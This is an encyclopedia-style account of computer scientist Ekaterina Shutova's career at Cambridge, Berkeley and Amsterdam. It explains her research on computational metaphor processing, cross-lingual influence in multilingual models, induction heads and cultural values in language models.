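# Ekaterina Shutova: career and research from Cambridge to Amsterdam

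## Education and posts in Cambridge, Berkeley and Amsterdam

Ekaterina (Katia) Shutova is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to interpret and produce human language. She received her doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 2011, worked in Berkeley, California, and returned to Cambridge on research fellowships. By September 2018 she had joined Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), where she became an associate professor. She first studied metaphor and now also studies language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Her research on them covers how they handle many languages, how they work internally and whose cultural values their answers reflect.

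### The field and its terms

Machine translation, web search and automatic question answering all depend on NLP. In the field's early decades, programmers mostly wrote the rules of a language by hand. Later systems learn patterns from large collections of text. For example, a program that counts which words occur near "bank" can make a fair guess at whether a sentence is about money or a river. Shutova works in computational semantics, the part of the field that deals with meaning.

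A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. One example is "a well-oiled political machine", from the abstract of a Shutova talk that Fernandez (2018) circulated in *CLS Speaker Series*. The target is a political system and the source is a mechanism. A listener who accepts the phrase also accepts some unstated conclusions, for instance that the system has parts with set functions and will run smoothly as long as someone maintains it.

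The choice of a metaphor's source can change how people see its target. *The Third Workshop on Metaphor in NLP* (Shutova, Beigman Klebanov and Lichtenstein, 2015) collects ten papers, including one by Hyeju Jang, Miaomiao Wen and Carolyn Rosé on an online support forum for people with breast cancer. Jang, Wen and Rosé point out that describing treatment as a journey makes the patient a traveller, while describing it as a battle makes the patient a warrior, who takes a more active stance.

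Computers have trouble with metaphor because the dictionary senses of the words are misleading. A program that looks up "machine" finds a device with moving parts and nothing about elections. Studies of large text collections find metaphors in every kind of writing, including scientific prose, so engineers can't dismiss these errors as rare. Shutova and her co-editors conclude that identifying and interpreting metaphor automatically is "indispensable for any semantics-oriented NLP application". That is a strong claim from the organisers of a metaphor workshop, and plenty of useful software ignores metaphor. The claim holds best for systems that have to draw conclusions from a text, since a metaphor implies conclusions without stating them.

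A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network has layers containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Text goes in as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer gives a probability for every word that might come next. A good model puts most of the probability on "sky" after "the clouds sailed across the". During training, a program compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. Over billions of these corrections, the model learns a great deal of grammar, fact and usage, including figurative usage, although nobody has taught it any of these separately.

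Developers can then adapt the model to a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand sentences that people have marked as literal or metaphorical. Few-shot learning teaches it a new task from only a handful of examples, which matters when marked examples are expensive or hard to find.

They are hardest to find outside English and a few other widely written languages. A multilingual language model is a single model trained on text in many languages. This makes cross-lingual transfer possible, where what the model learned from one language improves its work in another. For example, a developer might fine-tune a multilingual model on English film reviews and then use it to sort reviews in Swahili, with few Swahili examples or none. This saves a lot of labour, but a model that learned mostly from English text may also bring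 English-speaking assumptions to its answers in other languages.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output. A developer can print out every weight in a network and still not know why it gave a certain answer, because the weights were set by training and not chosen by a person. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), which Shutova co-wrote, notes that language models had overtaken people on well-known tests of language understanding. Such scores show how often a model is right, but not whether it uses the kind of knowledge the test was meant to measure. Interpretability researchers therefore look inside the model, for example by switching off some of the weights and checking which abilities suffer.

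### The doctorate and Berkeley

According to her Cambridge web page, Shutova received her PhD in 2011 from the Computer Laboratory, as the university's computer science department was then called, and Pembroke College. Doctoral students at Cambridge belong to both a department, for research, and a college. Shutova's thesis was on the computational processing of metaphor.

She next went to California as a research scientist at both the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a research centre in Berkeley, and the Institute for Cognitive and Brain Sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. She led a team that worked on the statistical modelling of metaphor, in which a program learns how people use words figuratively from patterns in large amounts of text, instead of using an expert's list of known metaphors. Such a list is always out of date because speakers keep making new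 ones.

ICSI was a natural place for this because it is the home of MetaNet, a project under the linguist George Lakoff to find metaphors automatically in several languages. *Međunarodni projekti i suradnje*, a page on international projects from the Croatian language institute IHJJ, describes MetaNet as a collaboration across several teams and campuses. The second affiliation fits an interest that Shutova kept after the job ended. Her later Cambridge page listed how the brain processes and represents meaning among her current topics, and the 2018 talk dealt with metaphor in brain imaging data as well as in text.

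Shutova's page has no dates for the Berkeley post, which came after her doctorate. The proceedings of the metaphor workshop held in Denver on 5 June 2015 list her as a co-chair from the University of Cambridge, so by then the Berkeley post had ended or overlapped with a new Cambridge affiliation.

### Two fellowships at Cambridge

Two fellowships in different departments funded her return. The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gave her a Postdoctoral Fellowship in the Department of Theoretical and Applied Linguistics. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research across disciplines, gave her an Early Career Fellowship at the Computer Laboratory. The division makes sense given what each body supports. Research on metaphor can belong to linguistics or computer science, because it covers both how people use language and how to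 build programs that can handle it.

The British Academy's scheme is for people at the start of an academic career. According to the Academy, it lasts three years and is meant to produce a significant piece of publishable research. According to the call for the 2014–15 round, relayed to staff in Bournemouth University's *2014-15 round of the British Academy's Postdoctoral Fellowship scheme now open* (2014), fellows should also gain enough research and teaching experience to have a better chance of a permanent lectureship by the end. The Academy expected to make 45 awards in that round, across all its subjects. Two of the linguistics projects in the British Academy's *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2013*, one on how languages acquire structure and one on contrasts between speech sounds, received £240,440 and £209,502.

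The Leverhulme fellowship works differently, because the university has to share the cost. Mladiinfo's *Early Career Fellowships at UK Universities* reproduces the terms for 2014–15, under which the Leverhulme Trust paid half of the fellow's salary, up to £23,000 a year, and the host university paid the rest. A fellow could also ask for up to £6,000 a year in research expenses, so the Trust would contribute at most £87,000 over the normal three years. At Cambridge, the Isaac Newton Trust runs a matched funding scheme for the other half of Leverhulme fellows' salaries, but there is no record of whether it contributed to Shutova's.

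Candidates need a research record but must not yet have held a full-time permanent academic post, according to the University of Manchester's *University secures eight Leverhulme early career fellowships* (2025). The Leverhulme Trust reported in its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) that the latest round drew more than 750 applications for 100 fellowships, a success rate of roughly one in eight, and called this career stage "a persistent pinch-point". Shutova may have applied in a different round, but her odds are unlikely to have been much better.

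The main benefit of such awards is that holders can choose their own subject. Most postdoctoral researchers work on a professor's grant, on a question set by the professor's proposal, whereas a fellow has her own salary and project. Shutova accordingly described herself at the Computer Laboratory as a Principal Investigator, the usual title for the person responsible for leading a research project. But the £6,000 a year provided under the Leverhulme terms, which covers travel, equipment or payments to people who label data, is far less than the cost of a doctoral student.

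She used this freedom to pursue a range of interests. Her list from this period has six entries, one of which covers metaphor, under "computational modelling of figurative language". Others include the joint modelling of language and images, multilingual NLP together with linguistic typology (the study of how the world's languages differ and what they have in common), text mining for experimental psychology, and methods that learn to interpret language from little or no hand-labelled data. Her later work on multilingual models and few-shot learning clearly starts from these interests, which she listed some years before large language models became the field's main tool.

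It is harder to establish when each fellowship began. Shutova's page gives no dates for them, and her name does not appear in the British Academy's lists of new postdoctoral fellows for 2012 to 2015, so either the award fell in another year or the lists are incomplete. To complete two consecutive three-year terms by September 2018, she would have had to start in the autumn of 2012, which leaves about a year for Berkeley. That is possible, but it seems likelier that the fellowships overlapped or that she left for Amsterdam before one of them ended. The Leverhulme rules allowed part-time fellowships over a longer period, and on her Cambridge page Shutova mentions both awards together as current.

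### Amsterdam

Shutova had moved to the Netherlands by 25 September 2018, when she opened the new season of the ILLC's Computational Linguistics Seminar. Fernandez, who also works at the ILLC, announced her as a member of the institute. The link under Shutova's name still led to her Cambridge home page, which suggests that she had not been there long.

The ILLC is an unusual workplace for a computer scientist because its staff come from both the science and the humanities faculties. The people it presented to outside evaluators in 2024 included specialists in proof theory, voting rules, sign language, the ethics of quantum technology and the structure of music. At Cambridge, Shutova had needed ties to two departments to cover the linguistic and computational sides of her work, both of which the ILLC covers. Her postal address is in the Faculty of Science.

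Dutch universities have three main professorial ranks: assistant professor, associate professor and full professor. Fernandez did not mention in the announcement which rank Shutova held on arrival. By 2024 she was an associate professor and led the ILLC's unit for natural language processing and digital humanities. There is no sign of a promotion since. The ILLC's undated staff page, *Dr Ekaterina Shutova*, does not list her rank, but "Dr" is the expected title for an associate professor. Full professors in the Netherlands go by "Prof. dr.", which the ILLC used for Raquel Fernández in the evaluation document.

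The short biography in the same document leaves out the Cambridge fellowships and goes straight from the doctorate to Berkeley. Its account of her current research differs considerably from the Cambridge list. The ILLC lists few-shot learning for language interpretation tasks, multilingual NLP, interpretability, and the generalisability and robustness of models, meaning whether a model still works on material unlike its training examples. It does not mention metaphor, the brain or the combination of language with images. Multilingual NLP is the only subject named outright in both lists, and it is also central to CulturAL, her European Research Council-funded project to adapt language models to more languages and cultures.

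## Research on metaphor, from the doctorate to tests of language models

In her thesis, *Computational approaches to figurative language* (2011), Shutova built what she describes as the first system to find and interpret metaphors in ordinary text on any subject. One part finds the metaphors and another replaces them with literal wording. *Statistical Metaphor Processing* (Shutova, Teufel and Korhonen, 2013) explains both parts in detail and reports the same main scores as the thesis. Shutova was still publishing on metaphor in 2024.

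### Why metaphor is hard for a program

Shutova, Sun and Korhonen (2010) reported in *Metaphor Identification Using Verb and Noun Clustering* that 241 of 761 sentences in a hand-marked sample of British texts contained at least one metaphor. To test how metaphor affects machine translation, Shutova and colleagues used the Google Translate of the time to translate 62 sentences with metaphorical verbs from English into Russian. Metaphor led to a wrong translation in 27 of them. For example, the program translated "stir" literally in a sentence about stirring excitement, where Russian needs a verb meaning "provoke".

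An older idea, from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in 1978, was to look for words used in unusual combinations. The verb "drink" normally takes a living subject, but in "my car drinks gasoline" its subject is a car. Dan Fass turned this idea into a program in 1991 and found that it caught too much. "She drank the whole bottle" is also an unusual combination, but it is a metonymy, which names a thing by something connected with it, in this case the container. Fass had to write rules and facts by hand to tell metonymy from metaphor, and nobody can write enough of them to cover a whole language. The idea also misses metaphors that have become routine. "Cast doubt" occurs 197 times in the British National Corpus, a large, balanced collection of British English, so it is not statistically unusual.

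### Finding metaphors from 62 examples

Shutova's system starts from 62 seed phrases that people marked as metaphorical, such as "stir excitement", "cast doubt" and "campaign surged". Each pairs a metaphorical verb with its subject or object. The system gets no description of the metaphors' source and target domains.

Next it sorts the 2,000 most frequent nouns in the corpus into 200 groups, according to the verbs they occur with. For "banana", it counts how often people eat, fry or sell one and how often one rots. It compares these counts for every pair of nouns and groups those with similar profiles. Concrete nouns end up with others of the same kind, such as tea with coffee and beer, but abstract nouns can end up with nouns that mean quite different things. "Marriage" and "democracy" share a group because English speakers talk about both as mechanisms that function, break down and need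 mending. Shutova and her co-authors call this "clustering by association", and the method depends on it.

The system also groups 1,610 verbs by the grammatical patterns they appear in and the kinds of noun they take. One group contains "stir", "pour", "sip", "spill", "swallow" and "boil", which are all used with liquids. A seed phrase then links a verb group to a noun group. For example, "stir excitement" links the liquid verbs to a group of feelings that includes anger, fear and pride. The system then searches the corpus for other pairs from the two groups and finds "swallow anger", a metaphor that was not among the seed phrases.

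The last step removes verbs that go with almost any noun, such as "remember", on the theory that people rarely use them metaphorically. The restrictions that a verb places on its nouns are its selectional preferences. The system measures their strength with a formula by the linguist Philip Resnik:

S_R(v) = Σ_c P(c|v) · log [ P(c|v) / P(c) ]

Here v is the verb, R is the grammatical relation (such as verb and direct object) and c is a group of nouns. P(c) is the share of all nouns in that relation that belong to group c, whatever the verb, and P(c|v) is the share when the verb is v. The formula sums over all the groups. Suppose that drinks make up 2% of all direct objects but 80% of the objects of "sip". If all other nouns form a second group, the strength of "sip" is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.02) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.98), or about 2.6 with natural logarithms. A verb that takes the same mix of nouns as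 verbs in general scores zero.

The system drops every verb that scores below about 1.32, which removes 31% of the candidates. In the real data, "sip" scores 2.92 with direct objects and stays in, while "employ" and "seal" fall just below the cut-off. The cut-off makes the output cleaner, but the system would also miss some real metaphors, such as "seal a victory".

To test the result, the researchers gave 78 sentences to five native English speakers with no training in linguistics. Half came from Shutova's system and half from a baseline, a simpler program used for comparison. The baseline replaced the groups with synonyms from WordNet, a thesaurus-like database. From "stir excitement" it could find "arouse fervour" but not "swallow anger". A phrase counted as a metaphor if at least three of the five judges agreed. By this standard, 79% of the phrases the system marked were metaphors (its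 precision), compared with 44% for the baseline. The individual judges averaged 94% when scored against the majority verdict.

With 39 sentences per system, 79% is 31 correct answers, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. It is more believable because one author also checked 200 of the system's sentences and found 76% correct. Of the 48 errors, 21 involved metaphors so conventional that their verbs behave like literal ones. For instance, "tackle" shares a group with "resolve", so a system given "tackle a problem" also marks "resolve a problem" as metaphorical.

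The tests did not measure recall, the share of metaphors in a text that a system finds, because no large corpus with marked metaphors was available. The researchers expected recall to be low with so few seeds. They reported that the system found 4,456 metaphorical expressions in the corpus, but according to a later count by Shutova's team, this is the number of sentences, which contain 1,512 different expressions.

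### Replacing a metaphor with literal words

To interpret a known metaphor in a phrase, Shutova's system looks for a literal verb with the same meaning. One of her examples is "a carelessly leaked report". The system first collects verbs that occur with the same surrounding words and ranks them by how likely the combination is. It then uses WordNet to discard verbs whose meanings have nothing in common with "leak". At this point "reveal" ranks first, followed by "issue" and "disclose".

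Some frequent verbs are themselves metaphorical or have the wrong meaning, so the system ranks the list again by how strongly each verb is associated with the noun. The score is the part of Resnik's formula that belongs to the noun's group, divided by the verb's total preference strength. A literal verb should be most strongly associated with nouns from its own subject matter, and a metaphorical one with nouns from its source domain. "Disclose" now ranks first with a score of 0.149, narrowly ahead of "discover" at 0.146, which would have been wrong. The output is "a carelessly disclosed report".

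Seven native speakers judged the system's top choices and found 81% both correct and literal, compared with 55% for a baseline without the second ranking. In another test, five people wrote their own paraphrases, and the system scored 0.62 against the baseline's 0.56 on a measure that covers the whole ranked list. The lead was smaller partly because people don't think of every good answer. For "stir excitement", most of them wrote only "create", so the system got no credit for "provoke".

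The two parts were tested separately, which was easier than practical use, where the second has to work on whatever the first finds. Shutova and colleagues also ran them together on 600 sentences, and one of the team judged the results. The combined system turned a metaphor into a correct literal phrase in 54% of cases. The article's headline figure of 67% also includes cases where the system mistook a literal phrase for a metaphor and replaced it with another literal phrase, which was harmless but not useful. In 21.5% of cases the new sentence meant something else. For example, the system replaced "follow" with "succeed" in a sentence about researchers who "follow the life and loves" of lions. Shutova and colleagues concede that this error rate makes the system less attractive for practical use.

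The thesis also covers logical metonymy, in which a speaker leaves out an activity that the listener can infer. "Begin a book" usually means to begin reading it, though for a novelist it may mean to begin writing it. Shutova's program lists the likely activities, identifies which sense of each verb applies and sorts the activities into classes. *A computational model of logical metonymy* (2013) describes this approach as more informative and accurate than earlier ones.

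### Berkeley and MetaNet

Linguists on Lakoff's MetaNet project instead built a store of metaphors by hand and linked each one to frames, which are descriptions of familiar situations and the roles in them. A frame for disease, for instance, would include a patient, a cause and a treatment. If such a store contains the metaphor of crime as a disease, a program can infer that the city is the patient and the police may be the treatment. Shutova's groups of words have no such labels, so her method can't explain the metaphors it finds, though it can find ones that no linguist has listed.

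In *Unsupervised Metaphor Identification Using Hierarchical Graph Factorization Clustering*, Shutova and Sun (2013) state that the MetaNet project funded their work, and Shutova's address on the paper is in Berkeley. This is the evidence that she worked with MetaNet, but it does not show what position she held in the project.

The study no longer used seed phrases. Its program arranges nouns in a network with several levels of generality, where a noun can belong to more than one group. "Democracy", for example, can connect to political systems, its literal group, and to mechanisms, its metaphorical one. Given the noun "fire", the program picks the six groups most strongly connected to it and drops the one about literal fires. The remaining groups include one of feelings and one containing "violence", "riot" and "war". The program then looks for verbs that "fire" shares with each group and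 keeps those typical of fire, such as "flare" and "blaze". It discards "start", because people can start almost anything. A search for the remaining verbs finds phrases such as "anger blazed".

Shutova and Sun tested this on ten common sources, including fire, war and disease. Two judges accepted 69% of the links the program proposed between a source and a group of targets. Two other people listed the targets they associated with each source, 63 links in all, and the program had found 61% of them. Shutova now had a recall figure, though only for the general links. Of the phrases the program marked in text, 65% were metaphors. The two judges agreed with each other 79% of the time, so the program was closer to the human level than the 65% alone suggests.

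### English, Spanish and Russian

A method that needs few or no labelled examples should be easy to adapt to another language. *Multilingual Metaphor Processing* (Shutova, Sun and colleagues, 2017) tested this with Spanish and Russian, and two native speakers of each language judged samples of the output. Shutova was back in Cambridge by then, and the article acknowledges her Leverhulme fellowship.

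| | English | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed phrases | 62 | 72 | 85 |
| Precision with seeds | 77% | 74% | 67% |
| Precision with seeds and hints about shared sources | 76% | 72% | 73% |
| Precision without seeds | 65% | 54% | 59% |

The hints specified in advance that certain targets share a source. They made little difference in English and Spanish, where the word statistics apparently contained this information already, but they helped in Russian. The seeds helped more. Leaving them out lowered scores by 8 to 20 points, although the version without them can find a wider range of metaphors because it isn't tied to the examples. Shutova and her colleagues attributed the lower scores in Spanish and Russian mainly to weaker software for analysing grammar and, for Russian, to messier text from the web.

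They also used the output to compare the languages. Most of the general metaphors appeared in all three, including violence as fire and crime as disease, but the wording often differed. Russian speakers have "mixed feelings", as English speakers do, but they can't "stir" excitement. In some cases the metaphors themselves differ. Heat is high or low in English, strong or weak in Russian and fast or slow in Spanish, where a low heat on the stove is *fuego lento*, a "slow fire". Intelligence is similarly described as height in English, strength in Russian and speed in Spanish.

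Other comparisons are less reliable. The program linked business with bombs and disease in Spanish, and money with sunlight in Russian, and the authors suggest that Russian speakers may see money as a way to improve their lives. But the Spanish text came from news reports and the Russian text from the web. Journalists tend to write about business when it is in trouble, so the contrast may be due to the kinds of text rather than the cultures. The authors acknowledge that different corpora may favour different metaphors. The examples about heat are more reliable because any speaker of the languages can confirm them.

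### The 2015 review and the early results

Shutova's 2015 review, *Design and Evaluation of Metaphor Processing Systems*, argued that metaphor researchers could hardly compare their systems because they had no common definition of the task and no shared test data. Citing the review, Shutova and colleagues wrote that systems trained on labelled examples typically reported a precision between 56% and 78%, and that the best of them often worked only within a limited subject area.

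By that standard, 79% on unrestricted text with 62 examples is a very good result. But the review's complaint also applies to Shutova's early work. Her judges saw only phrases that one of the two programs had marked, so the test could not measure what both had missed, and no other team could compare its system on the same task. A high figure can also mean little by itself. One team reported 95% accuracy on verbs of motion and cure in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a program that called every verb metaphorical would have scored 92%. Shutova's comparison with a baseline guards against that mistake. The best evidence for her method is that it still reached 77% in English in 2017, with new judges and different training text.

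Her next two studies used short phrases that people had already marked as literal or metaphorical, which made comparison easier. In *Black Holes and White Rabbits* (2016), Shutova, Douwe Kiela and Jean Maillard added information from images. People draw on what they know from seeing things when they understand a metaphor, and a program trained only on text lacks much of that knowledge. Combining text and images worked better than using either alone. In *Grasping the Finer Point* (2017), Marek Rei, Luana Bulat, Kiela and Shutova built a neural network that compares the two words of a phrase and learns from marked examples which kinds of similarity matter. The network also adjusts its representation of the other word to suit the noun, so that "dark" can count differently in "dark hair" and "dark humour". Unlike the method in Shutova's thesis, which had the advantage of needing hardly any marked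 data, the network depends on such data.

### Propaganda and tests of language models

In Amsterdam, Shutova used metaphor detection to help identify propaganda. In *Paper Bullets* (2023), she and her co-authors Daniel Baleato Rodríguez, Verna Dankers and Preslav Nakov trained a single model to recognise propaganda techniques and metaphors, because both can influence a reader's emotions. They tested it on news articles and social media memes. Adding metaphor detection improved propaganda detection, most of all for loaded language and name-calling, the two most common techniques. These are also the most likely to rely on metaphor, as when a writer calls opponents vermin.

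By 2024, language models could paraphrase a metaphor on request, without seed phrases or noun groups, but it was harder to tell whether they understood it. To test this, Xiaoyu Tong, Rochelle Choenni, Martha Lewis and Shutova released the Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH) that year. It has more than 10,000 paraphrases of metaphorical sentences from academic writing, news, fiction and conversation. The dataset uses metaphor paraphrasing, the task from Shutova's thesis, to test systems built by others.

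MUNCH also has 1,500 examples with unsuitable paraphrases, which act as a control. A model might choose a paraphrase because its words resemble the metaphorical word, without working out what the sentence means. For example, it might accept "a dripping report" for "a leaked report". People checked both the suitable and unsuitable paraphrases. Tong and her co-authors found the test challenging for LLaMA and GPT-3.5, but both models are now several generations old, so their results don't show what current language models can do.

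Newer models do well on metaphor tests, and researchers now ask what the scores mean. In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' interpretations match the qualities that a metaphor is meant to convey. They also varied the context to see whether a model keeps pairing the same metaphorical and literal words, and changed the grammar of sentences to see whether models became worse at detecting metaphors. They conclude that strong scores may come from a mixture of signals and are not good evidence of robust understanding. The unsuitable paraphrases in MUNCH address the same concern.

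In a 2025 study, Tamar Johnson, Shutova and colleagues in Amsterdam found a similar problem with analogies, which rely on the same kind of comparison as metaphors. They gave eight language models 872 Dutch word puzzles that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had worked on. A typical puzzle is "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?" The answer is "coop", but young children often say "egg", because it goes with "chicken". Overall, the models did at least as well as the children, but their results were less impressive once the researchers allowed for puzzles that association alone can solve. The team concluded that the models rely heavily on association. Association can't be the whole explanation, though, since the models' mistakes differed from the children's.

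Other researchers are studying how language models represent metaphor internally. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which also examines how to steer those representations, cites the 2010 paper in which Shutova first treated metaphor interpretation as paraphrasing.

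## Research on how language models share languages and cultural values

A multilingual model uses many of the same weights for all its languages, so training it on one changes how it handles the others. This makes cross-lingual transfer possible, but it can also interfere with what the model learned earlier. Much of Shutova's work in Amsterdam, a large part of it with Rochelle Choenni, measures how the languages in a model influence one another. This research began with language skills and later turned to cultural values.

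### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Training data attribution is a way to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure how much its error changes, but doing this for 10,000 examples takes 10,000 extra training runs. In *How do languages influence each other?* (2023), Choenni, Garrette and Shutova used TracIn, a faster approximation that Garima Pruthi and colleagues had published in 2020.

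TracIn compares gradients. The gradient of an example has one number for each weight in the model, which shows how fast the error on that example would rise if the weight increased. Training moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the error. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also reduces the error on the other. The formula adds up this agreement over the course of training:

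TracIn(z, t) = Σ_e ∇L(z, θ_e) · ∇L(t, θ_e)

Here z is a training example, t is a test example, L is the model's error, ∇L is the gradient and θ_e is the set of weights after pass e through the training data. The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the results. Examples with unusually large gradients would rank highest for almost every prediction, so Choenni and colleagues also divided each product by the lengths of the two gradients. Each pass then adds a value between −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions, and 1, when they point in the same direction.

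Suppose that a model has only two weights and goes through its training data twice. With invented numbers, the scores work out like this:

| Sentence | Gradient after pass 1 | Gradient after pass 2 | Influence on the Spanish test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (test) | (3, 4) | (0, 2) | |
| French (training) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 + 0.80 = 1.76 |
| Korean (training) | (4, −3) | (3, −4) | 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 |

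After the first pass, the dot product of the French and Spanish gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the French sentence scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Overall, the French sentence helped the model with the Spanish sentence, while the Korean sentence hindered it.

Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, separately for three tasks, using 2,000 examples in each of five languages. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether an Amazon review is positive. English, French, German and Spanish appeared in all three, with Russian, Korean and Chinese respectively as the fifth language. For 25 correct predictions per language, they examined the 100 training examples with the highest influence scores. When they retrained the paraphrase model without those examples, it became less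 confident in its correct answers, so the scores do seem to measure influence on the model's predictions.

Individual cases also look plausible. One Spanish test pair swaps two Romanian rivers, which makes the tributary the main river and changes the sentence's meaning. Its two most influential training examples were Spanish pairs that swap two other Romanian rivers, and the third was a French pair about Romanian rivers.

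Most languages relied more on their own examples than on those of any other single language, but much of the influence came from other languages. Scarce data did not fully explain this. When the researchers doubled the data for one language at a time in the paraphrase task, more than half of the most influential examples for every language except Korean still came from other languages. Reliance on other languages also grew from the second pass of fine-tuning onwards.

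In the inference task, about 60% of the influential examples from other languages were translations of ones the model already relied on in the test language, so they mostly reinforced the same information. In the paraphrase task, the figure was between 31% and 46%, which suggests that the other languages added something new. Translation may account for part of the sharing between languages, since translated sentences tend to resemble their originals. In the reviews, which customers had written in their own languages, reliance on the test language was about 10 percentage points higher, but the model still used many examples from other languages.

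These results come from 125 test predictions per task, on fairly easy classification problems. They also cover only fine-tuning. XLM-R had already learned from many languages before the experiment began, and the method required too much computation to apply to that earlier stage.

### Subnetworks for individual languages

Some developers try to limit interference by giving each language its own part of the model, called a subnetwork. Shutova, Choenni and Dan Garrette used this approach to improve grammatical analysis in languages with little data. They later studied whether such subnetworks form without anyone imposing them, in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023).

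They looked for these subnetworks among the attention heads, the units in each layer that control which other words the model draws information from. Starting with XLM-R fine-tuned on a task in one language, they repeatedly removed the 10% of heads that mattered least, until performance fell to 95% of its original level. The remaining heads formed that language's subnetwork. They then applied the subnetwork to a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all five languages, and used TracIn to see which training examples the model relied on.

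In most cases, the subnetwork relied more on its own language than the full model did, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random subnetworks of the same size, which the team tested for German, showed no such increase. So some specialisation arises by itself, but it is weak. In the review task, 35% of the German subnetwork's influential examples were in German, up from 33%, while the English share rose from 17% to 24%.

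Developers can also impose the division during training, by updating only a language's own subnetwork when training on text in that language. This method, called sparse fine-tuning, raised average accuracy on paraphrases from 74.8% to 78.4%. Contrary to what one would expect, some subnetworks became less specialised, including those for Korean in the paraphrase task and Chinese in the reviews. Random subnetworks trained in the same way specialised far more, and 97% of the influential examples for the English one were in English, but their accuracy averaged only about 56%.

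Across the training runs, more specialised subnetworks tended to be less accurate. The benefit of sparse fine-tuning seems to come at least partly from better sharing where the subnetworks overlap, and not from keeping the languages apart. Isolating a small language to protect it could therefore also cut it off from useful data.

### Removing parts of a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this ability depends largely on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "vintage cars" appears in a text and "vintage" comes up again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "vintage" and makes "cars" more likely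 to come next.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this directly on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find the induction heads, they fed each model the same 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) four times in a row. They scored every head by how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They then disabled the top 1% (about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads) or 3% by replacing their output with an average taken from ordinary text.

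As a control, the researchers disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers, because damage to certain layers might harm a model whatever the heads do. In another test, they left the induction heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. One task was to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar" after seeing ten labelled examples. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

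| Accuracy on repeated letters | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 1% of heads disabled at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Pattern blocked in top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads disabled | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% of heads disabled at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Pattern blocked in top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

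The paper's headline figure of about 32% refers to Llama's drop in percentage points, from 91.3% to 59.7%. With 3% of the heads disabled, the model was close to guessing. The heads also do more than copy exact repetitions. In another task, the model had to learn that any fruit followed by any animal was "Foo". Disabling 3% of the induction heads cut Llama's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% when random heads were disabled.

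Results varied more on ordinary language tasks. When Llama sorted subjective from objective sentences, disabling 1% of the induction heads removed 63.8% of the benefit it got from examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. But on a hate speech dataset, disabling induction heads had no more effect than disabling random ones.

If performance falls when a part is removed, the model was using that part, but other parts may also be needed. Crosbie and Shutova accept that other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning, and that they identified the heads by their behaviour, not by working out their internal computation. The blocking test strengthens their case because it disrupts the specific pattern of attention and still reduces performance by a similar amount. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of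 score to identify induction heads.

Shutova's group has also used blocking to study models that take both images and text. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked four models from the LLaVA series questions such as whether a door is to the left or right of a bed. They cut the connections between image and text one group of layers at a time and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. The lower layers pass general information about the whole image to the words of the question, the middle layers add details of the relevant objects, and the higher layers carry the combined result to the position where the model produces its answer. The study used only questions that the models answered correctly, so these findings may not apply when a model misreads an image.

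### Values that move between languages

Sharing between languages is harder to judge when people disagree about the right answer. A model that treats two languages alike may transfer knowledge well but lose differences that matter to their speakers. Han, Agrawal and Briakou call this loss "cultural erasure" in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025).

Shutova and her co-authors measure a model's values with the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, politics and other subjects. They used the 2017–2020 round, which covered 57 countries. Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Isabelle Augenstein had turned its questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Religion is _ to me", where the model chooses between "important" and "unimportant". The set has 237 sentences in each of 13 languages, and each language stands for one country. The model's probabilities for all 237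 sentences form a language's cultural profile, which researchers can compare with the survey answers from that country.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used these profiles to test whether fine-tuning in one language changes the values a model expresses in another. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian text from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, and on English news. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 sentences of Wikipedia or news text changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the test language, while the same number of sentences from religious texts changed between 9% and 43%.

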